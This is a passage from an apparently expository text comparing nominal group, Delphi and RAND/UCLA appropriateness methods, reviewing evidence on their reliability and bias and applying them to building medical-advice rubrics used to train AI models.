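In 1974, Van de Ven and Delbecq tested their nominal group technique against Delphi and ordinary discussion, with 20 groups for each. Murphy and colleagues describe the design. Each group had to define the job of a student dormitory counselor, a task with no single right answer. The researchers drew mixed groups at random from dormitory residents, housing administrators, faculty and academic administrators. They chose leaders who were good at running meetings, assigned them at random to nominal or discussion groups, and trained them for that type of meeting. The Delphi groups worked by post over two rounds.

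The nominal and Delphi groups produced about the same number of ideas, and both produced more than the discussion groups. The same was true when the researchers combined the number of ideas with members' satisfaction. The discussion groups had capable leaders too, so bad chairing probably doesn't explain their worse results. But the experiment didn't measure the quality of the ideas, and adding criteria doesn't always improve a rubric. In a later experiment (Jarboe, 1988), nominal groups also thought of more ways to keep teenagers from smoking and drinking than groups that followed a structured discussion.

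NGT has a weaker record on other tasks. Murphy and colleagues found ten experiments that compared the quality of decisions made by NGT groups and ordinary groups. NGT did better in five, about the same in four and worse in one. In seven comparisons with Delphi, NGT did better in one and Delphi in two, and the other four showed no difference. NGT tended to do better when researchers used a facilitator and kept close to the original procedure, but the one experiment in which it did worse than ordinary groups had also followed that procedure.

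Boje and Murnighan gave 324 students four problems with known answers, such as the diameter of Jupiter. Some worked alone, while others were in nominal or Delphi groups of three, seven or eleven. Each person made three estimates, and group members exchanged estimates and reasons in between. Some students claimed authority because they had taken an astronomy course or handled money in a bank. The nominal groups were less accurate than both the Delphi groups and a plain average of people working alone, yet their members liked the method best. Confidence rose with each estimate, but accuracy did not reliably improve, so a panel's satisfaction and confidence don't necessarily mean that it has written a good rubric. Murphy and colleagues count a 1982 paper by the same two researchers among those that found no difference between NGT and Delphi, so NGT's inaccuracy is not well established.

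The comparison closest to a medical rubric is *A comparison of formal consensus methods used for developing clinical guidelines* (Hutchings, Raine and colleagues, 2006). In England, 213 family doctors and mental health professionals joined four Delphi groups and four nominal groups. They rated how appropriate antidepressants and three psychological therapies were for three conditions. Everyone first answered a postal questionnaire. The nominal groups then met to discuss the ratings before rating again in private, while the Delphi groups received feedback by post. The researchers supplied the list that the nominal groups rated, so the study did not test idea generation.

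Agreement was closer in the nominal groups, but it was already closer in the first round, before anyone had met, so the discussion can't account for all of the difference. The meetings also didn't bring the ratings closer to the research evidence. The odds ratio for agreement with the evidence was 1.13 (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.61), where 1 would mean no difference between the methods.

Delphi was more reliable, meaning its results were more repeatable. Its kappa values were 0.88 and 0.89, against 0.41 and 0.65 for the nominal groups. This may be because the outcome of each meeting depends on who speaks first and who argues well. For a rubric developer, reliability matters more than closeness of agreement, because agreement among seven people in one meeting may mostly reflect how that meeting went. Hutchings and colleagues suggest a hybrid that would combine Delphi's reliability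 with the better understanding of disagreements that comes from meeting.

### Status and dominant speakers

Silent writing and private voting keep a few people from dominating the start and end of a meeting, but in the discussion between them, some people talk much more than others. Murphy and colleagues cite an observational study of six consensus conferences, a less structured kind of meeting in which a panel hears evidence in public and then confers. About a third of the panelists took part throughout, a third now and then, and a third hardly at all. Those with higher status and more relevant expertise spoke more.

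Talking a lot doesn't always bring influence. When groups in another experiment ranked equipment for surviving a crash on the moon, members thought the most talkative people had the most influence, but those who knew the right answers had more. In a third experiment, whoever solved a problem with a provable answer tended to prevail, whatever their rank, but higher-status members swayed the group on one of two questions of judgment. Many disputed rubric criteria are questions of judgment, so the patient on the back pain panel may well give way to the surgeon.

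The usual remedy is to hold separate meetings for people of similar standing. McMillan and colleagues give the example of pharmacists and the public. Neither group then hears the other's reasons, so some researchers add a joint session in which mixed groups discuss the combined results and rank them again. Private ranking also helps. In an experiment with 76 people that Murphy and colleagues describe, leaders were less likely to emerge when the organizers combined individual rankings than when the group had to agree or take a majority vote. However, the participants whose rankings were combined felt less involved.

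Burton (1987), in *The Acute Susceptibility of Nominal Grouping to Negativity*, reports that even slight negativity can significantly change the final vote. If the surgeon sighs when the patient's idea, H, comes up, it may lose points before anyone has considered it. A facilitator can reduce this risk by asking for questions about what an idea means before allowing arguments about its merit.

### The facilitator and the size of the group

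The facilitator can influence the list without voting. Suppose the facilitator merged D and F into one criterion, "gives safe advice about anti-inflammatory drugs." Members who want the drug and members who fear it could both support that wording, so the record would no longer show their disagreement. The facilitator should therefore copy ideas word for word and merge them only if everyone agrees. It also helps if the facilitator has no stake in the result.

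Murphy and colleagues review experiments on group leaders, which found that groups think of more options when the leader invites differing opinions and waits before giving their own. There is less research on neutral facilitators. One study found that they improved decisions, and another found that they may improve only the group's cohesion and the way it worked. Rushing the meeting is also a problem, because people's initial preferences have more influence on the outcome under heavy time pressure.

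McMillan and colleagues cite a recommended maximum of seven members, although published groups have had from two to 14. Boje and Murnighan offer some support for this limit, because people in their groups of 11 felt less free to contribute than people in groups of seven. But in a group of seven, one member's ballot can change the ranking. If a third family doctor had replaced the patient and voted like the first, D would have dropped to 9 points and F would have risen to 10, taking fourth place.

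A developer can run several groups and combine their results. In calculations from 1972 that Murphy and colleagues reproduce, the expected error of an average fell from 3.4 with five judges to 1.9 with 20, assuming individual errors of a typical size. Averaging reduces only random errors, not the effect of preferences that all the judges share.

### Why long lists defeat a nominal group

McMillan and colleagues recommend NGT for exploring ideas and Delphi for developing guidelines, which need agreement from more people. NGT is also poorly suited to long lists of criteria. If seven members choose five items each, at most 35 items can receive any points. On a list of 200 criteria, at least 165 would get none, and the group couldn't tell nearly essential criteria from absurd ones among them. Discussion would also take too long. If eight criteria take half an hour, 200 would take more than 12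 hours.

A better use of NGT is to have one or two groups propose criteria for a whole class of questions, such as those about back pain, and then ask a larger Delphi panel to rate them. Some teams skip the silent writing and give the group a list from published research. A language model could also draft the list. Starting from a list saves time, but it drops the part of the method with the best experimental support. Guideline developers who want a meeting but have a long list to rate have mostly used RAND's modified Delphi, the RAND/UCLA appropriateness method.

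## The RAND/UCLA appropriateness method: measuring agreement without forcing it

In the RAND/UCLA appropriateness method (RAM), panelists rate items privately, meet, and then rate them privately again. Panels have used it on lists of more than 3,000 items. Researchers at RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles, developed it in the mid-1980s to measure overuse, when patients have medical procedures they don't need, and underuse, when they go without procedures they do need. *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001) explains how to run it.

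Researchers already knew that doctors in some regions performed certain procedures far more often than doctors elsewhere. RAND's team found that the share of inappropriate procedures had little to do with how many an area performed, although it had suspected that the busy regions had more unnecessary ones. Robert Brook, who had first seen the need for such a method, later told a US Senate committee about a study that found both gross overuse and gross underuse of heart procedures in Britain, where doctors performed one-seventh as many as in the United States. *Assessing the Appropriateness of Care* (McGlynn, 1998) reports that US financial incentives meant to promote the best use of care had reduced necessary and unnecessary care alike.

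In RAM, a procedure is appropriate if its expected health benefit exceeds its expected harm by a wide enough margin to make it worth doing, regardless of cost. A rubric panel could apply the same test to a piece of advice. Panels already rate the appropriateness of quality indicators, which are checkable measures of care and are more like rubric criteria than procedures are. In *Development of AWaRe-Based Quality Indicators to Assess the Appropriateness of Antibiotic Prescribing* (2026), a South African panel rated 89 candidate statements for appropriateness and feasibility, and 61 made the final list.

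Fitch and colleagues think the common description of RAM as a consensus method is wrong, because its purpose is to detect when experts agree, without trying to bring them to agreement.

### The evidence and the list of scenarios

Before the panelists rate anything, the organizers review the research and send them all the same summary, which may take five to ten hours to read. They accept weaker studies than a strict systematic review would, because often nothing better exists. Fink, Brook and colleagues (1991), in *Sufficiency of Clinical Literature on the Appropriate Uses*, found 571 research studies on the first six procedures that RAND studied. Only about 10% were randomized trials, and two-thirds were retrospective. The summary gives the panel a common starting point and a way to resolve factual disputes during the meeting, though it can't settle every question.

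Meanwhile, clinicians and researchers write a list of scenarios, called indications. Each describes a kind of patient who might have the procedure, by symptoms, medical history and test results. The list should cover a wide range of patients and place each in only one scenario. Patients within a scenario should be similar enough that one rating suits them all. Meeting these aims can take many scenarios, but the list must be short enough for panelists to finish. Panelists with some practice rate about 150 to 200 scenarios an hour, and Fitch and colleagues consider more than 2,000 hard to manage.

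The usual way to build the list is to combine a few variables in a grid. For criterion D in the back pain rubric, which recommends an anti-inflammatory drug first, a developer might combine two age groups with the presence or absence of kidney disease and of a past stomach ulcer, making eight scenarios. Adding two more yes-or-no variables would make 32, including some combinations that doctors rarely see.

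The organizers also define every term. Doctors in different countries may mean different things by "high surgical risk," and panelists who read it differently are rating different patients. A Swiss panel on back surgery defined sciatica as acute if it had lasted less than six weeks and chronic if it had lasted more than six months. A rubric that gives points for advice on "severe" pain would similarly need to define "severe" for both the panel and the grader.

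### Rating alone, meeting, and rating alone again

The first RAM panels had nine members, and Fitch and colleagues recommend between seven and 15. They favor a mix of specialties, partly because doctors who perform a procedure tend to rate it as more appropriate than other doctors do.

They also suggest avoiding people who are highly domineering or who hold rigid views on the subject. This probably improves the meeting, but Murphy and colleagues found that leaving out people with extreme views can markedly change a guideline. If the organizers of a back pain panel leave out the best-known critic of anti-inflammatory drugs, they may find agreement on D only because of whom they invited.

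Panelists first rate the scenarios at home, usually without knowing who else is on the panel. A rating of 1 means that the expected harms greatly outweigh the expected benefits, and 9 means the reverse. A 5 can mean either that benefits and harms are about equal or that the panelist can't judge, so a panelist who knows a drug well and one who knows nothing about it could both answer 5. Some Delphi surveys avoid this problem by offering an "unable to score" option. NOHARM, a benchmark for medical advice from AI models, uses RAM's scale.

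The instructions tell panelists to use their own judgment and not to guess what other experts would say. They should imagine an average patient seeing an average physician in an average hospital, and ignore cost. For criterion B, which says a scan is usually not needed at first, they would therefore weigh the radiation and false alarms against the chance of finding something serious, but would not consider the price of the scan.

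The panel then meets for a day or two. Each member receives a sheet showing how many panelists gave each rating for every scenario, with their own rating marked. Only the moderator, usually a physician from outside the specialty, can see who gave which rating, and so can tell whether, say, the surgeons disagree with the cardiologists. Fitch and colleagues advise against asking a panelist why they differ from everyone else. A neutral question, such as how they would treat the patient in the scenario, can bring out the reason without identifying them as the outlier.

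After discussing each section of the list, the panelists privately rate every scenario in it again. The moderator reminds them that they don't have to agree. The nominal groups in Hutchings and colleagues' trial followed a similar procedure, and their results were less repeatable than Delphi's, so a careful procedure alone doesn't guarantee that another panel would agree.

### Real disagreement and misread wording

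The meeting is mainly meant to find out why ratings differ. Fitch and colleagues separate real disagreement, in which experts hold different views about the same patient, from "artifactual" disagreement, which comes from tiredness or misunderstanding. For example, a panelist may have circled the wrong number, or two panelists may have pictured different patients because the scenario was too broad.

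If a scenario is too broad, the panel splits it. In a heart disease example from Fitch and colleagues, one scenario covered patients with two diseased arteries whose exercise stress test was either negative or inconclusive. The panelists realized that they thought differently about the two results, so they rated them separately on the same line of the form, using a circle for negative and a cross for inconclusive. On the sample form, the panelist gives 6 for a negative test, which is in the uncertain range of RAM's scale, and 7 for an inconclusive one, which is in the appropriate range. The original scenario had therefore combined patients whom this panelist would have classified differently.

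A panel can also merge scenarios if the detail that distinguishes them makes no difference to anyone's ratings. Fitch and colleagues warn moderators not to split or merge scenarios too quickly, because panelists sometimes ask for a distinction and then find that it wouldn't change their ratings.

Suppose nine physicians rate criterion D as 2, 2, 3, 5, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 9. The moderator asks what sort of patient they had in mind. The low raters might describe a 75-year-old with kidney disease, and the high raters a healthy 30-year-old. If the panel then rated the two patients separately, everyone might agree that the drug is appropriate for the younger one and inappropriate for the older one. The person asking about their back hasn't said which patient they resemble, so the developer might rewrite D to reward an answer that recommends the drug only after asking about kidney disease and ulcers.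 The panel would then have to rate the new wording.

But the low raters might also have pictured a healthy 30-year-old and rated low because they think drugs should not come first. Splitting the scenario wouldn't resolve that disagreement, and under RAM it would stand.

Rewording was an important part of a RAND panel on chronic neck pain, which Coulter, Whitley and colleagues (2018) describe in *Determining the Appropriateness of Spinal Manipulation and Mobilization for Chronic Neck Pain*. Its 11 members included orthopedic, chiropractic and physical therapy experts. At the meeting, they replaced "radiculopathy," the medical term for symptoms from an affected nerve root, with "neurologic findings" in several places. They also deleted scenarios that combined definite radiculopathy with normal results on advanced imaging, which they considered contradictory. The panel began with 193 scenarios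 and finished with 186, of which 165 had kept their original wording. Specialists had compiled the original list using a literature review and an earlier panel's list, yet it still needed dozens of corrections. A rubric by one physician would probably contain similar flaws, and usually nobody would rate its items closely enough to notice them.

### How ratings become a classification

RAM classifies each item by its median, the middle rating when the ratings are in order, and by how widely the ratings are spread:

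- An item is appropriate if its median is 7 to 9 and the panel does not disagree.
- It is inappropriate if its median is 1 to 3 and the panel does not disagree.
- It is uncertain if its median is 4 to 6, or if the panel disagrees, whatever the median.

Under the classic rule, a nine-member panel disagrees about an item if at least three panelists rate it 1 to 3 and at least three rate it 7 to 9. The table applies this rule to invented final ratings for the back pain criteria. In this example, all nine physicians pictured the same patient, and the meeting did not change anyone's rating of D.

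| | Criterion | Final ratings | Median | Rated 1–3 | Rated 7–9 | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Covers warning signs | 8, 8, 8, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 9 | 0 | 9 | appropriate |
| B | Says a scan is usually not needed at first | 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 8, 9, 9 | 8 | 0 | 8 | appropriate |
| C | Advises staying active | 3, 5, 6, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 | 7 | 1 | 6 | appropriate |
| D | Recommends an anti-inflammatory drug first | 2, 2, 3, 5, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 | 7 | 3 | 5 | uncertain |
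| E | Says to see a doctor within two weeks | 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 | uncertain |

C and D have the same median. A developer who looked only at medians would accept both, and the "keep moving" and "ibuprofen" answers would tie, as they did under the plain 70% rule. Under RAM, D is uncertain because three physicians think it would do more harm than good. If the developer leaves it out for that reason, training favors the "keep moving" answer.

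D and E are both uncertain, but for different reasons. The panel is divided over D, whereas most members think the benefits and harms of E are about equal. A developer should therefore publish the reason along with the label.

American heart specialists have used the same three ranges to judge when patients should have procedures to restore blood flow to the heart. According to *Percutaneous Coronary Intervention Utilization and Appropriateness across the United States*, the terms changed in 2013 from "uncertain" to "may be appropriate" and from "inappropriate" to "rarely appropriate." "May be appropriate" describes E well, but using it for D would hide that a third of the panel objects.

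A panel can fall short of agreement without being in disagreement. Under the classic rule, nine panelists agree if no more than two of them rate an item outside the three-point range that contains the median. A, B and E meet this standard, but C doesn't, because three of its ratings are below 7. C is still appropriate, but with less support than its label suggests. *Selecting indicators for the measurement of low-value care using German claims data* (2025) includes a real example, a measure of opioid prescribing for acute back pain. Its median was 7, in the appropriate range, but the panel did not reach agreement.

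### A rule for panels of any size

The counting rule needs adjusting for other panel sizes. To register disagreement, European panels required at least three ratings at each end of the scale with eight to ten members, four with 11 to 13, and five with 14 to 16. Within each band, smaller panels are less likely to register disagreement because the required number is a larger share of the panel. Three people are 38% of a panel of eight but 30% of a panel of ten.

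Researchers in Madrid therefore developed a rule based on percentiles. It compares the interpercentile range (IPR), the gap between the 30th and 70th percentiles of the ratings, with a limit called the interpercentile range adjusted for symmetry (IPRAS). If $P_{30}$ and $P_{70}$ are those percentiles, then

$$\text{IPR} = P_{70} - P_{30}$$

$$\text{IPRAS} = 2.35 + 1.5 \times \left| 5 - \frac{P_{30} + P_{70}}{2} \right|$$

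and the panel disagrees if the IPR is larger than the IPRAS. The last part of the second formula measures how far the middle of the ratings is from 5, the center of the scale. When ratings center on 5, even a moderate spread can put people on both sides of the question. When they cluster near one end, it takes a wider spread to do so, and the limit rises accordingly.

For criterion D, the 30th percentile falls between the third rating, 3, and the fourth, 5. The spreadsheet method that the researchers used puts it at 3.8. The 70th percentile falls between 7 and 8, at 7.6. The calculation is then

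$$\text{IPR} = 7.6 - 3.8 = 3.8$$

$$\text{IPRAS} = 2.35 + 1.5 \times |5 - 5.7| = 3.4$$

D's spread of 3.8 is above its limit of 3.4, so the panel disagrees and D is uncertain, as it was under the counting rule. C's spread of 1.2 is below its limit of 5.35, so C remains appropriate.

The constants 2.35 and 1.5 have no theoretical basis. The researchers chose them because they best reproduced the counting rule's results on existing data. In the first 5,566 scenarios tested, the two rules differed on 96, or less than 2%. The percentile rule is therefore a good substitute for the older one, but this doesn't show that either rule sets the threshold for disagreement correctly.

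Fitch and colleagues prefer the percentile rule where the two differ. In one of their examples, six of 12 panelists rated an item 1 to 3, four rated it 6 and two rated it higher. Half the panel opposed the item and the other half leaned toward it. This counted as disagreement under the percentile rule but not under the counting rule, because only two ratings were in the top range. In another example, eight panelists rated an item 1 to 3 and four rated it 7 or 8. This counted as disagreement under the counting rule but not under the percentile rule, so the percentile rule classified the item as inappropriate. That result is harder to accept for a rubric, because if the item became a penalty, training would discourage advice that a third of the panel considered clearly appropriate.

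With nine raters, a single rating could also easily change the classification of a borderline item under either rule. If one physician had given D a 4 instead of a 3, D would have been classified as appropriate under both.

### Appropriate or necessary

A procedure can be worth doing without being something that every suitable patient should be offered. RAM's developers added a stricter standard, necessity, to measure underuse. A procedure is necessary only if it meets four conditions:

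1. It is appropriate.
2. It would be improper care not to offer it.
3. It has a reasonable chance of benefiting the patient.
4. The benefit is not small.

A treatment that seldom works but carries little risk could be appropriate but would fail the third condition, and one that reliably brings a slight improvement would fail the fourth. Brook described necessary care as so clearly right that a physician would think it unethical not to provide it. Patients can still decline care that is necessary in this sense.

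Panelists usually rate necessity by mail in a third round, again from 1 to 9, and only for items they have already classified as appropriate. An item is necessary if its median is at least 7 and the panel doesn't disagree. Otherwise it is "appropriate but not necessary," so doctors may do it but don't have to. Fitch and colleagues expect the share of appropriate items that are necessary to vary by procedure. Nearly all appropriate uses of heart bypass surgery may be necessary, but most appropriate uses of a diagnostic test such as endoscopy may not be.

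Specialties can differ over necessity as well. On a RAND panel about surgery for abdominal aortic aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in the body's main artery, vascular surgeons gave 221 scenarios an average necessity rating of 6.8, compared with 5.8 from the other physicians. *Effect of Panel Composition on Physician Ratings of Appropriateness* concludes that summary ratings can hide such a split. Neither rule for disagreement depends on who gave which rating, so a developer should also compare the groups' ratings.

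In a rubric, an answer must meet the necessary criteria and may meet those that are only appropriate. Most rubrics don't make this distinction. Under the reward formula used for HealthBench, an answer scores lower for missing any positive criterion, whether it is a warning about an emergency or an optional tip. Suppose the back pain panel rated A and B as necessary and C as appropriate but not necessary. If only A and B earned points, both answers would score 17/17, or 1.00, and training would no longer favor one over the other based on whether it advised the person to stay active.

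The developer might prefer to treat C as a bonus, adding its 5 points to the top of the fraction but not the bottom. The "keep moving" answer would then score 22/17, or 1.29. But training favors answers that score better than others to the same question, so the model would still learn to include C whenever it could. Advice is optional only if it earns no points. Having the panel rate it would still be useful, because later reviewers would know from the rating not to penalize answers that include it.

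Inappropriate items are natural candidates for penalties. An unnecessary item can still be appropriate, and Fitch and colleagues want moderators to explain this before the third round. Otherwise panelists may give a low necessity rating to advice they think nobody should give, even though RAM has already removed such advice at the previous stage.

### How far ratings move between rounds

Three studies show how ratings change after a meeting. In the earliest, *Physician Ratings of Appropriate Indications for Six Medical and Surgical Procedures* (Park, Fink and Brook, 1986), three panels rated the six procedures, and agreement was generally better in the final round. If one unusual procedure is left out, the panels agreed on 42% to 56% of the scenarios in that round and disagreed on 11% to 29%.

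In *Panellist consistency in the assessment of medical appropriateness*, McDonnell, Meijler and colleagues (1996) studied a Dutch panel of six cardiologists and six heart surgeons who compared drugs, bypass surgery and angioplasty (widening the artery with a balloon) as treatments for narrowed heart arteries. The panelists rated the scenarios at home and again six weeks later at a two-day meeting. Coulter and colleagues' neck pain panel rated manipulation (a controlled thrust to a joint in the neck) and mobilization (slower movements). It considered patients who had not had other adequate care and patients for whom other conservative care had failed.

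The table covers only the scenarios that stayed the same in both rounds. Each cell shows the percentage before and after the meeting.

| Panel and treatment | Agreement | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch heart panel: angioplasty compared with drugs | 43% → 62% | 7.1% → 3.5% |
| Neck panel: mobilization, no other adequate care | 13% → 37% | 3.0% → 1.2% |
| Neck panel: manipulation, no other adequate care | 23% → 33% | 3.0% → 0.6% |
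| Neck panel: mobilization, other care failed | 27% → 44% | 2.4% → 2.4% |
| Neck panel: manipulation, other care failed | 27% → 39% | 3.6% → 0.6% |

Agreement rose in every row, but on the Dutch panel between 89% and 92% of classifications stayed the same, depending on which treatments the panel was comparing. None moved from appropriate to inappropriate or the reverse. In the comparison of angioplasty with drugs, 91 scenarios left the uncertain category. Only seven of these did so because a disagreement was resolved while the median stayed in the same range. In the other 84, the median moved, so the meeting did more to firm up weakly held opinions than to resolve disagreements.

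Individual panelists' ratings changed more than the panel's did. Panelists moved between 3.5% and 18% of their ratings by at least three points, and one moved 7% of their ratings from one end of the scale to the other. McDonnell and colleagues think the largest changes probably corrected errors or resulted from new definitions. That is plausible, but they inferred it from the size of the changes and did not ask the panelists.

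All 12 panelists moved closer to the group's median on average. As in a Delphi, the ratings can't show whether better arguments or a wish to fit in moved them. But at least one panelist stayed about two points from the median in both rounds.

The Dutch data also show whether the ratings were logically consistent. Someone who prefers bypass surgery to angioplasty, and angioplasty to drugs, should prefer bypass surgery to drugs. In the second round, the panel's median ratings clearly broke this kind of rule in only 1.3% of scenarios, whereas half the panelists did so in more than 3% of theirs. This modestly favors panels over single authors, since a group's median can be more consistent than many of its members' ratings. The meeting didn't make the medians more consistent, since the panel's figure had been 0.9% in the first round.

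The neck pain panel classified about half of its 186 final scenarios as uncertain, mostly because the median ratings fell in the middle of the scale. It disagreed on fewer than 3% of the scenarios. It rated only 9% to 20% of scenarios appropriate, depending on the treatment and the patient's earlier care, partly because the list deliberately included poor candidates for treatment. A rubric developer who accepted only items rated appropriate could also end up with a short list, especially where the research is weak.

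For mobilization after other care had failed, the neck pain panel disagreed on four scenarios before the meeting and on four different ones afterward. Its rate of disagreement therefore stayed at 2.4%, even though discussion had settled the original disputes and revealed new ones. Because the panel did not have to reach a consensus, the new disputes remained in the results.

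## Would a different panel choose the same criteria?

A developer normally convenes only one panel, so it never learns what a second would have decided. Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998), in *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*, tested RAM by convening three panels for coronary revascularization (surgery or angioplasty to restore blood flow to the heart) and three for hysterectomy (removal of the womb). Specialty societies nominated the experts, and the researchers drew nine for each panel by stratified random sampling, which should have given the panels a similar mix of specialties. The three panels for each procedure then rated the same scenarios independently.

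| Verdict | Agreement between pairs of panels | Kappa across all three |
|---|---|---|
| Revascularization is inappropriate | 95%, 94%, 96% | 0.52 |
| Revascularization is necessary | 93%, 92%, 92% | 0.83 |
| Hysterectomy is inappropriate | 88%, 70%, 74% | 0.51 |

The researchers also applied each panel's verdicts to real patients who had undergone these procedures. The share of cases judged inappropriate varied by 100%, so someone using one panel's standards would report about twice as much overuse as someone using another's. The share judged necessary varied by only 20%.

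### How 95% agreement can mean a kappa of 0.52

Kappa gives no credit for agreement that two panels would reach by chance. If $p_o$ is the share of identical verdicts and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Suppose two panels each judge 200 candidate criteria and each rejects 11. Six of the rejected criteria are the same, and each panel also rejects five that the other accepts. The panels give the same verdict on 190 criteria, or 95%. But because both accept nearly everything, they would agree on about 90% even if each had picked its 11 rejections at random:

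$$p_e = 0.945^2 + 0.055^2 = 0.896$$

$$\kappa = \frac{0.95 - 0.896}{1 - 0.896} = 0.52$$

If the panels had instead each rejected 100 criteria and still agreed on 190, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.90. This difference in chance agreement is probably why the revascularization panels had a much higher kappa for necessity than for inappropriateness, although they agreed slightly less often on necessity. Kappa can be that high only if the panels judged a sizable share of the scenarios necessary. Chance agreement also explains how the hysterectomy panels, which disagreed on up to 30% of scenarios, had nearly the same kappa as heart panels that disagreed on about 5%.

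A developer needs both figures. In the example, the raw percentage shows that a second panel would change only 10 of the 200 verdicts. Kappa reflects the weaker agreement on rejections, as the second panel would have accepted five of the 11 criteria that the first one rejected. If the developer turned rejected advice into penalties, nearly half the penalties would depend on which panel met.

Fitch and colleagues call the heart panels' reliability good and the hysterectomy panels' "less than adequate." They suggest that panels are most reliable when they can extrapolate from solid research and when the outcomes are fairly objective. That is plausible, and it would be a problem for rubric developers, who most need a panel where research is thin. But it is a conjecture based on two procedures, and their kappas for inappropriate use are almost identical.

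### More repeat panels

Three panels on cataract surgery had a similar kappa, 0.53. *Reproducibility of measures of overuse of cataract surgery by three physician panels* (1999) compared a panel of ophthalmologists, a multispecialty panel that met, and a multispecialty panel that worked by mail. The panels scored 2,894 scenarios, and the researchers then matched the records of 1,020 cases to them.

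| | Ophthalmologists | Mixed panel, met | Mixed panel, by mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios rated inappropriate | 0.4% | 6.6% | 7.3% |
| Real cases rated appropriate | 92% | 92% | 70% |
| Real cases rated uncertain | 8% | 7% | 26% |
| Real cases rated inappropriate | 0.1% | 1.9% | 3.5% |

Across all the scenarios, the two mixed panels look alike and the ophthalmologists look lenient, but among real cases the ophthalmologists look similar to the mixed panel that met. The 1,020 real cases fell into only 259 of the scenarios, about 9%, and few of them were the kind that the mixed panel objected to. A developer with two panels' lists of criteria could run the same check by scoring a sample of real answers with both. If few answers trigger the disputed criteria, the disagreement will have little effect on training.

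Washington and colleagues compared three panels that met with one that worked entirely by mail, for revascularization and hysterectomy, and the two methods agreed about as well as panels that meet agree with each other. Kappa between the methods was 0.57 for overuse of revascularization, 0.70 for overuse of hysterectomy and 0.76 for underuse of revascularization. No revascularization case was rated inappropriate by one method and appropriate by the other, and only three of 636 hysterectomy cases were. Each study had just one mail panel, so the stricter verdicts of the cataract mail panel may have had more to do with its members than with working by mail.

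All these panels judged procedures. A 1993 comparison by Kastein and colleagues, which Murphy and colleagues describe, is closer to writing a rubric. Two Delphi groups, each made up of family doctors and specialists, chose criteria for judging how family doctors handle abdominal pain and constipation. Each group left out nine criteria that the other included, and 88% of the criteria were common to both.

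Other matched groups agreed less. Three groups of primary care doctors wrote step-by-step plans for treating indigestion and sinusitis from the same research summary and draft. Their indigestion plans were similar, but one group's sinusitis plan was quite different from the other two. In another experiment, two groups of 27 chose similar priorities for promoting women's health but ranked them differently. "Healthy weight" came first in one group, with 22% of the votes, and near the bottom in the other, with 5%. Two panels might therefore agree on which criteria belong in a rubric but disagree about how many points each deserves.

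Murphy and colleagues conclude that the choice of individual panel members has some influence on the result, but not a great deal. They call the evidence weak because most studies compared only a few groups.

### Why a favorable review and a critical trial can both be right

Lawson, Gibbons and colleagues (2012), in *The appropriateness method has acceptable reliability and validity for assessing overuse*, reviewed 37 studies of RAM. When raters repeated their ratings, test-retest kappas ranged from 0.64 to 0.81. Kappas between panels ranged from 0.52 to 0.83. Both ends of the between-panel range match the revascularization results of Shekelle and colleagues, so the review adds less independent evidence about agreement between panels than its size suggests.

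Shekelle and colleagues called RAM "far from perfect," while Lawson and colleagues found it acceptable, even though Paul Shekelle was an author of both papers. The two judgments differ mostly because they concern different uses of a panel's verdicts. Lawson and colleagues support using RAM to study why some places perform more procedures than others. A panel that is too strict inflates the overuse rate at every hospital, so the comparison between hospitals may still be fair. Shekelle and colleagues also accepted comparisons of this kind, but they opposed using a panel's verdicts alone to direct an individual patient's care, because the decision would then depend on a single scenario that another panel might have classified differently.

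According to Fitch and colleagues, critics of RAM object that its results can vary with the panel's composition. In RAM's defense, *SEaRCH™ expert panel process* argues that hardly any other kind of expert panel has been tested as much. That testing is an advantage, but it mostly shows how large the variation is, and users still have to decide whether that much is tolerable.

Rubrics fall between the two uses. A criterion written for one question is like a verdict on one patient, because it can decide which of two answers training favors. Random errors in such criteria may partly cancel out across thousands of questions, but an error in a shared criterion raises or lowers the reward in every conversation where the criterion applies, so shared criteria need the more reliable panel.

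### Specialists favor what they do

The panels in Shekelle and colleagues' experiment had similar members, but verdicts change more when the mix of specialties changes. Murphy and colleagues describe three experiments that each compared a panel from one profession with a mixed panel. Scott and Black (1991) studied gallbladder removal, Leape and colleagues (1992) studied carotid endarterectomy (an operation to clear a narrowed artery in the neck), and Coulter, Adams and Shekelle (1995) studied spinal manipulation for low back pain.

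| Share of scenarios rated appropriate | Single-profession panel | Mixed panel |
|---|---|---|
| Gallbladder removal | 29% (surgeons) | 13% |
| Carotid endarterectomy | 24% (surgeons) | 14% |
| Spinal manipulation | 33% (chiropractors) | 9% |

The same pattern appears inside mixed panels. Kahan and colleagues (1996) divided panelists into doctors who perform a procedure, doctors in related fields and primary care doctors. Those who performed coronary angiography, an X-ray of the heart's arteries, rated 58% of its uses appropriate, compared with 45% for doctors in related fields and 23% for primary care doctors. Across six procedures, performers' ratings were on average about one point higher than those of primary care doctors. Angioplasty was an exception. The related group, which included surgeons, approved of it slightly more often than the cardiologists who perform it.

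Murphy and colleagues offer two explanations for why specialists favor their own techniques. Specialists may know the research on those techniques better, or they may know too little about the alternatives. The ratings can't show which is true. On a back pain panel, physiotherapists might favor criterion C, advice to stay active, for either reason.

Patients and clinicians also choose differently. In a 1987 study that Murphy and colleagues describe, two groups of people who had had strokes and one group of clinicians each listed the situations in which a stroke patient most needs to communicate. The two patient groups' lists had 52% of situations in common, but the clinicians' list matched the patients' lists on only 37%. A second panel of clinicians might have confirmed the first panel's list without adding the situations that only patients had listed.

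*A systematic review of factors affecting the judgments produced by formal consensus* (Hutchings and Raine, 2006) covers 22 studies of differences within groups and 30 that compared groups. Specialty was the only characteristic that consistently affected judgments, and there was no clear pattern between countries. Hutchings and Raine recommend panels with several specialties because these can take account of a wider range of opinion. They also found that people are more critical of performance criteria that will apply to them. A developer's staff might be critical of a criterion that their model often fails, which is a good reason to leave them off the panel.

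Members of a mixed panel don't necessarily have equal influence. In Kahan and colleagues' data, primary care doctors moved further toward the group's median after the meeting than other doctors. The developer should therefore keep a record of each specialty's first-round ratings. If the primary care doctors opposed a criterion before the meeting and accepted it afterward, someone should find out what persuaded them.

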